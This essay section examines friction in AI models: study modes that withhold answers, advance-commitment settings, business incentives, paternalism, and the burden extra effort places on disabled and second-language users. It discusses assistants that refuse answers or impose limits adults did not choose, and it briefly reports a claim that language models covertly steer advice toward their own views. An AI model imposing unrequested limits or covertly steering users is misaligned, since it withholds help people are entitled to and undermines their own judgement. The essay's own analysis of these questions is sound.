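### Study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that guide students with questions and hints. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a randomised test of OpenAI's version, study mode, with more than 300 college students. Some used study mode to prepare for exams, and the rest used web searches and videos without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, perhaps partly because technical problems cut into their study time. Nobody in the test used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether the higher scores came from holding back answers.

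Adding an AI tutor to a course can also lower students' grades and participation. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a US university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The researchers suggest that the tutor may have reduced students' engagement with their existing learning activities. A study mode could have the same effect if students used it instead of their coursework.

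Students can also leave a study mode. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team agrees that standard ChatGPT can act as an "answer machine". OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework.

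Google is bringing its Guided Learning features to Search and Google Classroom (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). But a learning mode does little if students can get the answers from another of the company's products. The Next Web reports that a child-safety group found Google's AI Mode readily completing homework for minors, and that schools could not turn off the AI features without blocking Search.

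### Committing in advance

On Saturday, a student who wants to practise algebra the next day could tell her assistant to give only hints on Sunday. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls tools of this kind "commitment interfaces", which enforce a person's present wishes on their future self. Another example is a browser extension that locks someone out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, while Apple's Screen Time lets people easily ignore the limits they set.

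Friction that a person chooses has an advantage over friction that a developer imposes, because people who would be worse off with it can decline it. In the earlier example, practising was worth −1 to the student on Sunday and handing the work over was worth 0. Suppose the assistant makes her spend a few tedious minutes before it will give full answers, which lowers the value of handing the work over to −2. She will now practise, as she had planned. A second student has no present bias but would gain too little from practice, so it is worth −1 to her on any day. The same friction makes her practise too, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. If each student could decide on Saturday whether to add the friction, only the first would add it.

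*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) examined a scheme that let learners enter an online learning platform only with a current booking and recorded whether they kept it. Learners did not choose to take part, so the scheme avoided the usual problem that few students use voluntary study aids. The researchers report that it succeeded where merely nudging students to schedule their work had failed in an earlier study. But the two studies took place in different settings, and the researchers did not randomly assign learners to the scheme.

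OpenAI's Study Hours let teenagers or their parents choose times when study mode is on by default. Adults could use the same feature. A hobbyist might ask for hints instead of answers on weekends, and a woman who intends to write her own letters might ask the assistant to remind her of that whenever she requests one. People need a way to change such settings, because a plan made in advance can be wrong. A ten-minute wait before the change takes effect would discourage impulsive changes while still letting someone whose child has just fallen ill switch the setting off.

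### Would a company want to offer these designs?

Whether friction is profitable depends on how a company earns its money. Chen and Gero's participants sent about 2.1 messages per paragraph to the ordinary chatbot, 3.4 to the one that only asked questions and 6.0 to the one that wrote single sentences. A company that earns more when people chat longer could therefore profit from giving hints, even long after they stop being useful. For a company that charges a flat subscription, the extra messages would only add costs.

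People who received feedback on their offloading asked for help on 87% as many exercises as those with AI alone, so a company that charges by use has less reason to offer it. Planning scaffolds might appeal to employers who pay for better work, but could drive away customers who judge an assistant by how helpful it feels. Study modes probably make a product easier to sell to schools and parents. Advance commitments pose little risk to the company as long as people keep using the assistant during the hours they set. A company like Meta, which plans to fund its agent with a share of transactions, has little reason to help users do their own shopping.

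### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. The soft form only checks that the choice is informed, while the hard form overrides even an informed choice. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that someone could rightly pull him back if there were no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river, but that if he might get across safely, others should warn him and let him decide.

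The same design can be soft or hard depending on whether the user can refuse it.

| Design | If the user can easily refuse | If the user cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | Soft at most | Hard |
| Own attempt first | Soft at most | Hard, but usually brief |
| Feedback on offloading | Soft | Soft, though it can become nagging |
| Planning before a draft | Soft at most | Hard, but usually brief |
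| Study mode | Not paternalistic if the user turned it on | Hard |
| Advance commitment | Not paternalistic if the user set it | Disputed if the user set it; hard if someone else did |

The last case is disputed because the person agreed on Saturday to something they object to on Sunday. Whether a design is paternalistic also depends on the designer's motive. A company that adds friction to keep people chatting is not being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for their good.

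The sample specification in *SIGMA* (2026) stays within the soft form by having the model explain any risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, go much further. They want AI systems to present conflicting arguments instead of a ready-made conclusion, so that users have to judge for themselves. They accept easy answers for low-stakes searches, but they argue for compulsory friction elsewhere on theoretical grounds, without testing it on users. A person might reasonably want such a system when checking a medical decision but find it very annoying when choosing a laptop.

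Even soft paternalism can involve hidden pressure. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) argues that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, although all six models it evaluated could argue either side of a question with almost no trace of their own view. Similarly, an assistant that asks "Would you like to write this yourself?" could go from checking what someone wants to making her feel guilty for wanting it. It should ask once, offer both options plainly and accept the answer.

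### Effort costs some people more than others

A design that slightly inconveniences one person can exclude another. Chen and Gero's four-key design takes both hands, so someone who can use only one could not read the reply. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a fluent reader but not for someone with dyslexia, and typing 20 words can be slow and painful for a person with arthritis. Someone writing in a third language who has to draft a response first may struggle with grammar when she wants to work on the argument. The extra 11 minutes for a brief are much harder to find at the end of a double shift.

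The averages from the experiments hide much of this. Everyone in the feedback and scaffold experiments spoke English as a first language, so the results don't cover second-language writers. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which withholding answers discouraged less skilled learners and made them more dependent on the system. In the course tutor trial, the estimated harm to grades was greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Somewhat reassuringly, the effect of feedback did not vary detectably with people's confidence or how much they liked hard thinking.

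These differences are a strong argument against giving everyone the same friction and a weaker one against friction that people can turn off, though turning it off can also take effort. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), people OpenAI wrongly places in the teen version can verify their age and ask to leave it. An adult who needs an assistant because of a disability should not have to prove anything to get a direct answer. Designers can also add friction only to the part of the task that matters. An assistant could correct a dyslexic man's spelling without comment and still ask him what he remembers about the friend he is writing to.

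### Whose idea of a good life?

People who design friction may also be imposing their own tastes. A programmer who loves debugging may think everyone should learn it, just as David Murray thinks everyone should agonise over a wedding toast. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, asks whether individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination has the standing to say what flourishing is, and leaves the question open. A company that decided this alone would be deciding it for many people who live very differently from its staff.

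One reply is that every default shapes choice. When a student pastes in an exercise, the assistant has to respond somehow, and a complete solution is no more neutral than a hint. Always finishing the job assumes that the result is what matters. This is true, but it shows only that developers have to choose a default, not that they may lock people into it. Giving a hint first, and the answer if the student asks for it, leaves the student freer than refusing to give the answer.

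A better reply is that designers impose very little if users decide when they get hints and can change their minds. The drawback is that many people never change a setting, including some who would be glad they had. Developers can reduce this problem by offering the choice at a useful moment, such as when someone first mentions an exam, instead of burying it in a menu. Some people will still miss out, but for adults acting for themselves, that seems better than making everyone else work for answers they have good reason to want.

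### Children, students and employees

Children are the clearest exception, because they often can't yet judge what they would lose. MacIntyre's seven-year-old would happily let a machine win at chess in return for candy. Parents override such choices all the time, and setting Study Hours is similar. It is less obvious that a company should decide. OpenAI automatically moves users into the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18. That is defensible for safety, but estimated age is a crude guide to how much help someone needs with algebra. Age matters within childhood too. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* criticizes Google's school version for treating a sixth grader and a high-school senior the same. A 17-year-old should have much more say than a younger child, particularly over a hobby that no school has set.

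Teachers often set the aim of students' work. When an assistant in a university's homework system refuses to write an essay, it protects the purpose of the course and is fair to classmates who wrote their own, so the refusal is not simply paternalistic. *Relying on LLMs* (2026) reports interviews with computer science instructors. Five wanted guardrails by default for writing assignments and programming quizzes, because students might not choose a study mode. Most saw no need for them when students were just looking something up. One suggested that the assistant say at the start that it will guide the student's thinking and give the correct solution at the end. Three would accept a full draft once the student had answered questions and worked through an outline. These are sensible compromises, but students can easily bypass guardrails, and those who don't want to learn will find another chatbot.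 Outside coursework, assistants should treat university students like any other adults.

Schools also need a say over the tools they use. Common Sense Media reports that Google turned on Gemini features by default in schools that already used its AI products, without asking them first, and that several administrators found out only afterwards. If a teacher's aims justify limiting students' choices, the software company should not set those aims for her without her knowledge.

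Employers may require friction for reasons other than the employee's own good, as when a hospital makes staff check an AI-written dose to protect patients. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, the behavioural scientist Renée Richardson Gosline reports that small delays or prompts to review AI output helped people catch more errors without meaningfully lengthening the task. She argues that companies have to build in such checks because they can't rely on individuals to notice their own biases, and should vary the checks as people get used to them. Gosline has a stake in this finding because she has a book in praise of friction coming out, but the result is plausible, since checking a draft takes much less effort than planning the whole document.

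Friction meant to help employees develop is harder to justify unless the employer also allows time for it. A manager who makes junior staff plan every brief but still expects the same number by Friday is only making their day longer. In other cases, the company wants speed and the employee wants to keep a skill she may need in her next job. She could reasonably ask to write some of her reports herself, and her employer would lose little by agreeing if the reports were good and on time.
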